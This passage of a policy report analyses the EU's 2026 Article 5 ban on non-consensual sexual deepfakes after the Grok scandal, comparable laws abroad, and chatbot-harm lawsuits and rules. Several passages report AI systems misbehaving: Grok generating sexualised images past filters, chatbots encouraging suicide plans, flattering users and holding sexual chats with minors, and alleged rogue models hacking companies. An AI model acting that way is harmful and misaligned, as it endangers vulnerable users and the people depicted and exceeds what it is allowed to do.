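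The scandal had less influence on the ban's wording. The drafters could put the ban together from existing definitions, although nobody seems to have had a complete draft waiting for years, as the supporters of the American oil spill law did. The law's consent formula closely follows the GDPR and was already in the Council's March position. Its definition of child sexual abuse material comes from a 2011 directive on crimes against children.

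The same law postponed the duties for high-risk systems, a delay the Commission had proposed before the scandal. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices. Arba Kokalari, the other MEP in charge of the bill, told Parliament that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". The ban may have helped MEPs who disliked the delay to accept it. Because of the delay, people whom a faulty hiring system rejects in 2027 will have less protection, though most will never know that an AI system was the reason for their rejection.

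### What Article 5 now forbids

The European Union added two points to Article 5. Point (ba) concerns realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without that person's consent. Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material. It makes no exception for consent and, as recital 11 explains, also concerns material that is wholly synthetic. (Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. They don't create obligations by themselves, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles.)

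For both points, a new paragraph 1a sets out who breaks the ban. A provider, the company that puts the system on the market, breaks it in either of two situations:

1. The provider intends the system to generate such material.
2. The system's design or capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

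A deployer, the party that uses the system, breaks the ban only by using it to make such material. Accidentally producing the material or lawfully using a system whose provider should have installed better safeguards does not break the ban.

Consent under point (ba) has to be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it has to cover the generation of the image. Publishing nude photographs of oneself is not consent to new artificial ones. Under Recital 12, a provider who intends a system to generate sexual images of real people needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. The recital also allows for medical uses, including emergencies in which a patient can't consent.

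Whether an image counts as realistic depends on the person depicted, not the scene. A believable nude of a politician on the moon would count, even if the body looked nothing like the politician's own. The ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or edits that leave the degree of exposure and the sexual activity unchanged, such as a new background for an existing nude photograph.

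Intimate parts are the genitals, pubic area, anus, bare buttocks and bare female breasts. Recital 12 explicitly excludes partly nude pictures that show neither these parts nor sexual activity. Article 5 therefore does not ban an ordinary bikini picture, even if its only purpose is to humiliate the woman in it. The ban would probably cover some of the tiny or transparent bikinis that users requested, but not a large share of the images in the four counts, which were the images that caused the scandal. Many of the sexualised pictures of children may also be outside point (bb), because the 2011 directive requires sexual conduct or sexual organs. Other laws may still apply to them.

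AI Forensics had argued in January for a wider approach that also covered bikini edits and images that remove a Muslim woman's hijab. There are reasons for the ban's narrower scope. Under Recital 14, the ban is a justified limit on free expression partly because it is closely tailored, and a rule against all unwanted edits of clothing would catch satire and fashion apps. But the ban would not help many of the women whom Grok put in bikinis, even though their case inspired it.

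Under the earlier classification, the ban is a use prohibition for deployers. It is not a capability prohibition, since according to Recital 12 it should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. The second rule for providers is closer to a duty to reduce a risk, because a company may sell a system that could produce the forbidden images as long as its safeguards are good enough. The ban is on the list of prohibited practices and carries the corresponding fines, but in substance much of it requires companies to take precautions.

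### An app, an image generator and an open model

A dedicated nudification app is the simplest case. Its intended purpose is to undress people, so its provider breaks the ban even if filters block some requests. However, the AI Act does not count people as deployers when they use a system for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so a pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate is probably not covered by Article 5. The pupil's conduct is a matter for criminal law, and recital 15 confirms that the ban does not rule out prosecution.

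A general image generator such as Grok has many lawful uses, so whether the ban covers it depends on the second rule. An authority would ask whether users can repeatedly get the forbidden images without technical tinkering. In January, they very likely could on Grok's own website and app, given the nudity that AI Forensics found there. On X, the bikini edits were just as easy to reproduce, but most were not explicit enough to be forbidden.

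The next question would be whether the safeguards were good enough. Filters that users can get around with indirect wording are a problem, because recital 12 calls for precautions against foreseeable circumvention. The provider also has to respond to reports, and one that leaves known misuse uncorrected would be in a weak position. When CCDH checked on 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on X.

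This rule should be easier to enforce than the older ban on manipulative systems, because an authority does not have to prove harm to anyone. It can test the system with ordinary prompts and check the output. Such tests could produce illegal images of children, so recital 13 treats compliance testing as legitimate where national law allows it.

The new law also gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for systems built into very large platforms, and for systems whose provider belongs to the same group as the maker of the underlying model. Grok on X meets both conditions, and the separate Grok app meets the second. The office can therefore act against the app, which the Digital Services Act did not cover.

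The hardest case is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters for anyone to download and run. Article 5 applies to AI systems, and the AI Act generally treats a bare model as a component of a system, so a developer who publishes only the parameters may not be a provider for this purpose. Somebody who builds a website around the model is a provider, as is somebody who retrains it to produce nudes and offers the result as a finished tool.

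Even when the developer supplies a complete system, it is unclear how much tinkering counts as "significant technical modification". Deleting a filter can take one line of code. Retraining a model on a small set of pictures takes more effort, but a hobbyist can still do it. The one concession in Recital 12 is that the way a provider releases a system, including as open source, affects which corrective measures are reasonable. A developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

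AI Forensics audited Spaces, small web applications that developers share on Hugging Face alongside AI models. The Next Web reported that only 3 per cent of the Spaces in the audit moderated their own output, although Hugging Face's rules forbid non-consensual sexual imagery. Under the new ban, an authority could act against the maker of each Space, but the underlying model would remain available for others to build new ones. The EU chose not to write a capability prohibition, which would apply to the model itself.

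### How clear is "reasonable and adequate"?

Recital 12 explains when safeguards are "reasonable and adequate". They must be reasonable for the specific system, and they are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Its examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Critics can fairly object that a company cannot know in advance from the phrase alone whether its safeguards comply, even though a wrong guess exposes it to the Act's highest fines.

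This helps a company that can compare itself with its competitors. If other image generators refuse a simple request to undress someone and one does not, that one is behind the state of the art. It is less useful in borderline cases. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital allows safeguards that only reduce its likelihood sufficiently, and nobody has quantified "sufficiently". On a service that gets several hundred thousand such requests a day, a filter that stops 99 per cent of them would still let through thousands of images.

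A precise rule would have drawbacks too. Grok's users switched to indirect wording once xAI blocked the obvious requests, so a fixed list of filters would have been out of date within months. Product safety laws often use similarly open standards, which regulators and courts clarify case by case. Until they do that for this ban, cautious companies will probably block more than the law requires, and companies that don't expect an inspection will do very little.

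### Fines and the first days of enforcement

The maximum fine for large companies is the same as for the other prohibited practices. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that for small and medium-sized companies the limit is €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, whichever is lower. The makers of most nudification sites are probably small. A site with a turnover of €1 million a year would risk a fine of at most €70,000, which its owner could treat as a cost of doing business. An order to shut down would worry the owner more, if an authority could enforce it.

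The first evidence on compliance is discouraging. Nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online in the EU on 2 December, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, which did the research for Green MEPs, estimated that the ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU.

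Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green MEP who has been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". The Green MEPs wanted stricter enforcement, but there is little reason to doubt their finding because anyone can check whether a website is still online. The finding covers only the first day, though, and regulators need time to investigate. The Irish AI office, which shares responsibility for enforcement, was five months old.

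The one site that seemed to have disappeared was subject to Estonian law. This fits the idea that the ban works best on companies within reach of an EU authority, although one site is weak evidence. The companies that send visitors to the other sites may be easier to pressure than the sites themselves. The Commission sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they prevent the spread of nudification tools. In January, Apple and Google had left Grok in their app stores even though both had removed similar apps by lesser-known developers.

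## Deepfake bans in other countries

Outside the EU, governments have mostly dealt with sexual deepfakes through criminal law and rules for online platforms. Several acted well before the Grok scandal. Some countries punish making a fake nude, while others punish only sharing it. Britain also punishes supplying the tool.

### South Korea

In August 2024 South Koreans learned of chat rooms on the messaging service Telegram where members shared sexual deepfakes of people they knew, as The Korea Herald recounts. Most of the victims and offenders were teenagers. Police began a national crackdown on 28 August. Within a week they had also opened their first investigation into Telegram, for aiding and abetting, according to OPB's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024). Telegram replied that it was removing content that users in Korea reported.

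Making a sexual deepfake was already punishable by up to five years in prison, but only if the maker intended to distribute it. Watching or keeping one was legal. Journalists had pointed out this gap two years earlier. *Ex-Girlfriend and Unspecified Women's Sexual Exploitation 'Deepfake' Viewers Cannot Be Punished*, by Jo and Jang, described a man who had put his former girlfriend's face on another person's body and posted the videos on Instagram. Police could arrest him but could not act against the people who watched the videos.

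South Korea's National Assembly tightened its law on sexual deepfakes on 26 September 2024, about a month after the scandal broke. Making one now carries up to seven years in prison whether or not the maker meant to share it, and buying, saving or watching one carries up to three, CBS News reported. In November the Assembly also let police work undercover in digital sex crime cases with adult victims, which they could previously do only when the victims were children. Of the 273 members present, 272 voted in favour, according to The Star's *South Korea permits undercover investigations of digital sex crimes targeting adults* (2024).

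The scandal probably sped up a change that South Korea would have made eventually. Police had handled 156 deepfake cases in 2021 and more than 800 by late September 2024, Dawn reported, so pressure was already growing. But legislators had left the gap in the law open for two years after the press described it, and without the scandal they could easily have left it for several more.

### The United States

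In October 2023, girls at two American high schools found out that classmates had made fake nudes of them. Two of them, Elliston Berry of Aledo, Texas, and Francesca Mani of Westfield, New Jersey, both 14, campaigned for new laws. Berry's pictures stayed on Snapchat for months, until the office of Texas senator Ted Cruz contacted the company. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. One post drew about 47 million views before X took it down.

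Since 2022, US federal law had let victims sue someone who shared real intimate pictures of them, but the statute did not mention fakes, and no specific federal crime covered either kind when the victim was an adult. Some states had gone further, including Virginia, which extended its law on non-consensual pornography to deepfakes in 2019.

US senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible, within a week of the Swift images. The Senate passed it without opposition in July 2024, but the House never voted on it and the bill lapsed. The Senate passed a new version in January 2026, at the height of the Grok affair, and sent it to the House.

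Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the other bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, and congressional leaders put it into a year-end spending package, which then collapsed. The next Congress passed the bill in four months, with a House vote of 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or fake. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. The Act does not forbid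 making a fake nude or selling software that does. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that when Grok's images spread in January 2026, Cruz called them "a clear violation of my legislation". Only the criminal part of the Act was in force at that point.

The school cases very likely caused this particular law. Cruz built his campaign for it around Berry, and the 48-hour rule addresses the problem she had with Snapchat. Some federal law on sexual deepfakes would probably have passed without her, because members of Congress had introduced bills before October 2023 and states were already legislating. The Swift images attracted far more attention, but the bill they inspired had a harder time. Having a senator who would keep reintroducing the bill helped Berry's cause more than hundreds of millions of fans helped Swift's.

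Attempts to ban the tools themselves have come from US states and cities. In Minnesota, a group of women discovered in 2024 that a man they knew had used a nudification site on photographs of more than 80 women. He had not shared the results, so he seemed to have broken no law. State legislators responded with a bill that set penalties of up to $500,000 per violation for companies that give Minnesotans access to such tools, but it did not pass in 2025. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney used existing consumer law to sue the operators of 16 nudification sites. California made it easier in 2025 to sue businesses that knowingly supply services to sites producing sexual deepfakes.

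### Britain

Britain had already written much of its law when the Grok scandal broke. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share a sexual deepfake without consent, and the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) made it a crime to create one. The second act became law in June 2025, after members of the House of Lords pressed for the new offence, but the offence could not take effect until ministers signed regulations. Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2025) records that when the government was asked in July 2025 for a start date, it answered "in due course".

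In the UK, Grok clearly sped up a rule but did not cause it. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall (2026), in *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*, told MPs on 12 January 2026 that the offence would come into force that week. A minister signed the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) on 15 January, but the offence did not begin until 6 February. On 14 January, according to Westminster Brief's *Social Media* (2026), a record of the debate, a Liberal Democrat peer asked why it had taken Grok to make ministers act urgently when they could have acted for months. The minister who replied did not explain the delay.

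A person commits the offence by intentionally creating a "purported intimate image" of another adult without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. The image has to look like a photograph or film and appear to show the person in an intimate state. Asking someone else, anywhere in the world, to make such an image is a separate offence, even if it is never made. Both offences carry a maximum of six months in prison under current rules. "Intimate state" has the same definition as in the sharing offence, which Kendall said includes people in their underwear. British law therefore covers some pictures that the EU's ban leaves out. Courts may still have to decide whether a bikini counts, which would matter a great deal for images like Grok's.

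The UK's plan to ban nudification tools also predates the Grok scandal. The government announced it on 18 December 2025, in a strategy on violence against women and girls. In *Protecting young people online at the heart of new VAWG strategy*, the government justified the ban partly by citing an incident in the Spanish town of Almendralejo, where perpetrators had used such apps to make nude images of 20 children. England's Children's Commissioner had also been calling for a ban. After the scandal, Kendall promised to add it to the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament. The ministers' *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) credits the December strategy and a proposal by Baroness Bertin for the amendment. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, and the offence covering nudification tools took effect on 29 June.

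Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think it was for that use. The maximum sentence is three years, and company directors are liable if they consented to or connived in the offence. Suppliers have a defence if they prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual images. Internet companies that merely carry or unknowingly host a tool are exempt, provided they remove it promptly once they know.

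It's unclear how the offence applies to a general tool like Grok. Andrews's *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK nonconsensual explicit deepfake ban* reported that Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons technology committee, doubted in January that a ban seemingly limited to single-purpose apps would cover Grok. The final text does not require a tool to have a single purpose. A prosecutor could argue that a reasonable person who had seen what users were doing with an image editor would regard it as a nudification tool. The supplier could answer that nearly everyone uses it for something else. The government gave police some help on 15 October 2026, three and a half months after the offence began, by publishing non-statutory guidance, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

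Hanson and Levitt list AI models among the things the offence can cover. A separate offence in the same Act concerns tools for making sexual images of children. Possession of such a tool is enough to commit it, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. The UK government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that offenders retrain ordinary image models on abuse material and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks such material, found one web page linking to models of 128 named victims. The possession offence comes close to a capability prohibition, since someone can commit it without producing an image. But the factsheet states that the offence does not criminalise AI developers whose models others misuse.

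The Grok scandal's clearest effect on the substance of British law may be a less publicised rule, a 48-hour deadline for platforms to remove intimate images. Baroness Owen, one of the peers behind the creation offence, had proposed the deadline along with a register of known images. The government refused both in December 2025, but by April both were in the Act, the register as a power that ministers may use, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). Campaigners had already been asking for these measures, and the American deadline offered a precedent, but the scandal is the most obvious change in those four months.

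### Australia

Australia's regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, could already order websites to remove intimate images, including altered ones, but it was less certain that the federal crime of sharing private sexual material covered fakes. In 2024 Parliament resolved this with a law that set a maximum sentence of six years in prison for sharing real or fake sexual material of an adult without consent, or seven if the person sharing it also created it. The law does not criminalize making a fake without sharing it.

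The Australian government announced its deepfake bill on 1 May 2024, after a series of killings of women had led to protests across the country. It introduced the bill a few days before newspapers reported in June that someone had made fake nudes of about 50 girls at Bacchus Marsh Grammar, a school near Melbourne. The bill became law in August. Publicity about the school case may have helped it pass, but the plan came from anger about the killings.

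### Blocks and investigations after Grok

On 10 January 2026, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia followed a day later. Neither country passed a law first. The Malaysian regulator had already cited a 1998 statute against sending obscene content over communications networks, and it promised to keep the restriction until X had effective safeguards, especially for women and children. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X offered assurances.

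The blocks may have contributed to X's decision on 14 January to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes, but other governments were acting at about the same time. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's governor called for one on 14 January. Nobody outside the company can say which of these mattered most.

Other governments mainly relied on existing laws. According to Hendrix and Jahangir, India's technology ministry demanded a report from X on 3 January and was not fully satisfied with the answer. Canada's privacy commissioner extended an existing investigation of X to xAI, while the minister for AI ruled out banning X and pointed to a pending bill against sharing sexual deepfakes. In Brazil, Andrews reports, the data protection authority joined consumer officials and prosecutors in recommending safeguards and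 threatening further measures. Ireland's communications minister held users, not X, responsible, which the Irish Examiner described as a break with the rest of the government.

India also tightened its rules in February 2026, cutting the time platforms have to comply with an official removal order from 36 hours to three and requiring labels on AI-generated media. The government had published a draft of the labelling rule in October 2025, but that draft did not include the shorter deadline, so the Grok affair may have contributed to that change.

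### What each ban targets

| Law | Person who makes the image | Person who shares it | Supplier of the tool | Platform | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's 2024 amendment | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | No | Yes | No | Must remove within 48 hours of a request | No |
| Britain's laws of 2023 to 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Must remove within 48 hours of a report | Only if made or adapted for this use |
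| Australia's 2024 Act | Only if they also share it | Yes | No | No, but a separate law allows removal orders | No |
| EU's Article 5 | Only in professional use | No | Yes | Only if it provides the tool | Not by itself |

South Korea is the only one of the five to punish adults for merely viewing a deepfake of another adult. None of these laws bans a general image model just because it can produce fake nudes. The laws differ mainly in how many offenders the authorities have to find. To enforce a law against makers and sharers, the police may have to identify thousands of people. Laws against tools have far fewer targets, but many of those operate from abroad. The British offence covers acts committed overseas by UK nationals and British companies, but it does little about a site that foreigners run from another country.

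### Arrests, charges and fines

South Korea has the most enforcement to report. Police received an average of 1.85 reports of deepfake sex crimes a day before the crackdown and 12.66 a day in its first four weeks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day*. The number of crimes can hardly have increased sevenfold that quickly, so most of the rise must reflect victims coming forward. Arrests also rose, from 267 between January and August 2024 to 963 between 28 August 2024 and the end of March 2025, according to Seol's *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes*.

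Of those 963 suspects, 93 per cent were teenagers or in their twenties, and police formally detained only 59. Longer maximum sentences may not matter much to offenders this young. Courts had also been lenient under the old law. Fewer than a third of the 87 people indicted for deepfake crimes since 2021 went to prison, according to ABC News' *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict*.

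Deepfake sex crimes have continued in South Korea. During a crackdown on online sex crime from November 2024 to October 2025, deepfakes made up 1,553 cases, or 35.2 per cent, more than any other category. The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026) quotes Heo Min-sook, a researcher at the National Assembly, warning that images ruin victims' lives while the authorities are still trying to identify the offender. The figures can't show whether the new law deterred anyone, because police were looking much harder than before.

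British figures are discouraging too. For *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates*, Fflur Jones of the charity Refuge obtained data from 25 police forces in England and Wales through freedom of information requests. The forces recorded 21,905 offences of intimate image abuse between July 2021 and February 2026, and 4.8 per cent led to a charge or summons. The rate fell from 5.8 per cent in the first full year to 4.5 per cent in the year to June 2025, as reports rose and the number of people charged stayed flat. The data leave out London's Metropolitan Police and cover every kind of intimate image abuse, mostly with real pictures. The creation offence took effect only in the last month of the period. Still, the same officers will have to investigate deepfakes, and many cases fail for reasons that new offences don't fix. In more than half the cases where police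 had identified a suspect but nobody was charged, the victim had withdrawn or could not continue.

Ofcom can impose much larger penalties, up to £18 million or 10 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Its case against X was still open in October 2026, nine months after it began, and Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records no provisional finding. Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content after X fixed a separate fault that let unverified accounts see pornography. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom could not investigate illegal images produced by Grok's separate app, because the Online Safety Act does not cover that kind of service.

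Before the tool offence existed, Ofcom had to pursue Undress.cc, a nudification site, for failing to check visitors' ages. The company paid £50,000 for that and £5,000 for ignoring a request for information, and it stopped serving British users soon after the investigation opened. In September 2025, an Australian court ordered a man to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfakes of prominent women. The eSafety Commissioner had brought the case under the older civil rules.

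### Free-speech objections

Few people defend making fake nudes of a classmate, and the serious objections to deepfake bans concern the remedies, which can also remove lawful speech. The most prominent example is the British government's dispute with X. Ofcom can ask a court to block a site in the most serious cases, and during the scandal ministers were reportedly considering a ban on X. Sarah Rogers, an American under-secretary of state, warned that no response would be ruled out if they did so.

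Kendall had already told MPs on 12 January that the matter was "about tackling violence against women and girls", not restricting free speech. A Liberal Democrat peer called the free-speech argument a cynical distortion designed to shield platforms. These are good answers about the images, but they don't address blocking X. By Kendall's own figure, 19 million people in Britain use X, nearly all of them for lawful purposes. A better reply is that, under the Online Safety Act, a court may order a block only if it is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm. The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia affected less lawful use because they covered Grok and left X available.

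In the United States, the argument has centred on the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that platforms will delete images before checking whether they are lawful, since the Act protects platforms that remove a lawful picture in good faith and exposes them to penalties if they leave an unlawful one up. Unlike American copyright law, the Act gives the person whose post is removed no right to a counter-notice. Trump added to these worries when he told Congress that he would use the law himself because, he said, nobody got treated worse online. Supporters reply that a request must include a signature and a good-faith statement that the image is non-consensual, and that a victim can't wait weeks while an image spreads. Both sides have a point, and a right of appeal after removal would meet much of the objection without delaying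 removal.

Laws against individuals risk punishing people who did not know what they were looking at. South Korean legislators addressed this by adding the word "knowingly" to the rule on possession and viewing. Asia Business Daily's *Possession and Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Crime Material Punished* describes the debate between the parties that preceded the change.

Britain's tool ban can also be criticised as too broad. Hanson and Levitt confirm that it covers generators of intimate images whether or not the people shown consent, so it also applies to a service for adults who want artificial nudes of themselves. A supplier can avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable steps against abuse, but a small company may prefer to leave the market rather than take on that burden of proof. People who make images have a defence of "reasonable excuse", which Parliament left undefined.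 The government must publish a review of how the defence works by February 2028.

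## Chatbot harms and the rules that followed

People blame chatbots for some harms graver than a fake nude, including deaths, but most of the rules that followed forbid little. They require companies to remind users that they are talking to a machine, refer suicidal users to a crisis line, or check users' ages. New York went further in October 2026, when it banned a dozen chatbot features for children.

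### Incidents from Replika to ChatGPT

In an early case, in February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the American company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Press reports and the authority's own tests had shown that the app had no real age check and gave children unsuitable replies. The authority acted on a risk and did not cite any death. It used the GDPR, as it had against Clearview, and fined the company €5 million in 2025.

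Replika's users also showed how attached people can become to a chatbot. When the company removed erotic role-play from the app, users mourned as if they had lost a partner, Goutbeek (2026) recounts in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre. The company reversed the change.

The lawsuits over teenagers' suicides began with Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, and other families followed. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with several families.

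In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. The scandal arose without an identified victim because the document showed that the company had approved the conduct. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the day after the report.

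Later that month the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. According to their complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam and encouraged his plan. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards, and that he had been at risk for years before he used it. Goutbeek counted at least seven further suits against OpenAI related to suicide by April 2026. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) reported that in March a father sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had encouraged his son to plan an attack and later to take his own life.

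### The states go to court

Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026 in the first state suit over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had written to more than a dozen technology companies asking for stronger safeguards against delusional outputs and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

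Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June, and its suit also named the chief executive, Sam Altman. The suit combined claims of product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*. The Canadian province of British Columbia sued in September. On 14 October eight more states filed separate suits in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All of them except Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and the group is much smaller than the 42 that sued Meta in 2023, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

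The eight states are suing OpenAI under consumer-protection law, accusing it of presenting ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others. The Associated Press article *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they also accuse the company of creating rogue AI models that hacked into other companies. Idaho's complaint alleges "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

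The allegations may all predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states respond that nobody knows whether the current product is less dangerous. The watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

None of these suits depends on a new prohibition, but they could still produce rules, because a settlement that requires safety measures works as a rule for one company. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by nearly every state over social media addiction for $18 billion and agreed to new safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. It promptly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

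### What the rules forbid and what they require

| Rule | What it forbids | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law, 2025 | No particular chatbot behaviour | Notices that the chatbot is not human; referral of suicidal users to crisis services |
| Illinois's therapy law, 2025 | Offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional; letting AI conduct therapy or make treatment decisions | Clients' consent before a therapist uses AI on recorded sessions |
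| California's SB 243, 2025 | No general ban | Reminders every three hours for minors; a self-harm protocol; measures to keep sexually explicit material from minors |
| Laws in nine more states, 2026 | Little outright; some bar manipulative techniques aimed at minors | Regular reminders; crisis protocols; in most states, measures against sexual or romantic exchanges with minors |
| New York's second companion law, 2026 | Twelve features for minors | Age checks |
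| GUARD Act, a federal bill | AI companions for minors; sexual conduct with minors; soliciting minors to commit self-harm or violence | Age checks; notice that a chatbot is neither human nor a professional |
| Britain's planned regulations | Nothing beyond existing offences | Assessing and reducing the risk of illegal content |
| China's draft rules, December 2025 | Content that encourages suicide or manipulates users emotionally | Reminders after two hours; a human to take over in a suicidal crisis; guardians' consent for emotional companionship |

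State senators introduced California's SB 243 in January 2025, after Garcia's lawsuit but before the other scandals. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* notes that Adam Raine's death and the Meta story later brought the bill more attention, which probably helped it pass that October. A technology trade group dropped its opposition after amendments because the bill no longer amounted to "an overbroad ban on AI products", CalMatters (2025) reported. Two child-safety groups switched their support to a rival bill, AB 1064.

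AB 1064 came close to a capability prohibition. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of specified harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he feared it would amount to a total ban for minors. In September 2026, he signed stricter duties into law instead of reviving that approach. Developers must assess a chatbot's risk to children, show how they tried to remove that risk and submit to an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

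By June 2026, eleven states, including California and New York, had chatbot laws (Eichen and Leong, *Chatbot laws*, 2026). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) found that all of them require reminders that the chatbot is AI and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend the protocol to threats against other people, and Georgia and Washington to eating disorders. Oregon lets users sue for $1,000 per violation. Washington goes further than most by restricting "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors, such as imitating a romantic partner or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

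### New York's twelve features

New York's 2025 state budget regulated AI images more strictly than chatbots. It criminalized using AI to create sexual content with a minor's likeness, but only required companion chatbots to carry disclaimers and refer users to crisis services, according to BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025).

New York senators introduced a stricter chatbot bill in January 2026. It gained urgency after parents, including Adam Raine's mother, Maria, spoke publicly, according to Hoodline (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, citing "too many tragic incidents" (Gioino, 2026). The lawsuits very probably caused this ban, which came seventeen months after the state had required only disclaimers.

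New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the list. For users under 18, a chatbot may not, among other things:

- suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions
- claim a personal or professional relationship with the user
- present outputs as its own opinions or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user
- use personal information that the user shared more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session
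- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse
- encourage the user to keep secrets, withdraw from others or avoid professional help
- produce sexually explicit material

The law covers companion apps and any other generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language, except tools confined to purposes such as customer service or a business's internal work. A company can offer the forbidden features only to users it has verified are adults. A user's own statement of age counts only if the user claims to be a minor. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and can add to the forbidden features by regulation. García Majado wanted the European Commission to have a similar power over Article 5.

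The bans are broad, and Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several categories are loosely worded or undefined, so it is hard to say where ordinary responsiveness ends and a violation begins. Two of the bans may even hinder suicide prevention. Read literally, the ban on unsolicited questions about a user's emotions could stop a chatbot from asking a withdrawn teenager how they feel, and the twelve-hour limit on personal information could stop it from connecting today's message with a despairing one from yesterday. The law leaves the 2025 crisis-referral duty in place, so companies will have to comply with both the duty and the bans. The attorney general could resolve the conflict through regulations, but there is little time before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

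### Therapy, Congress, Britain and China

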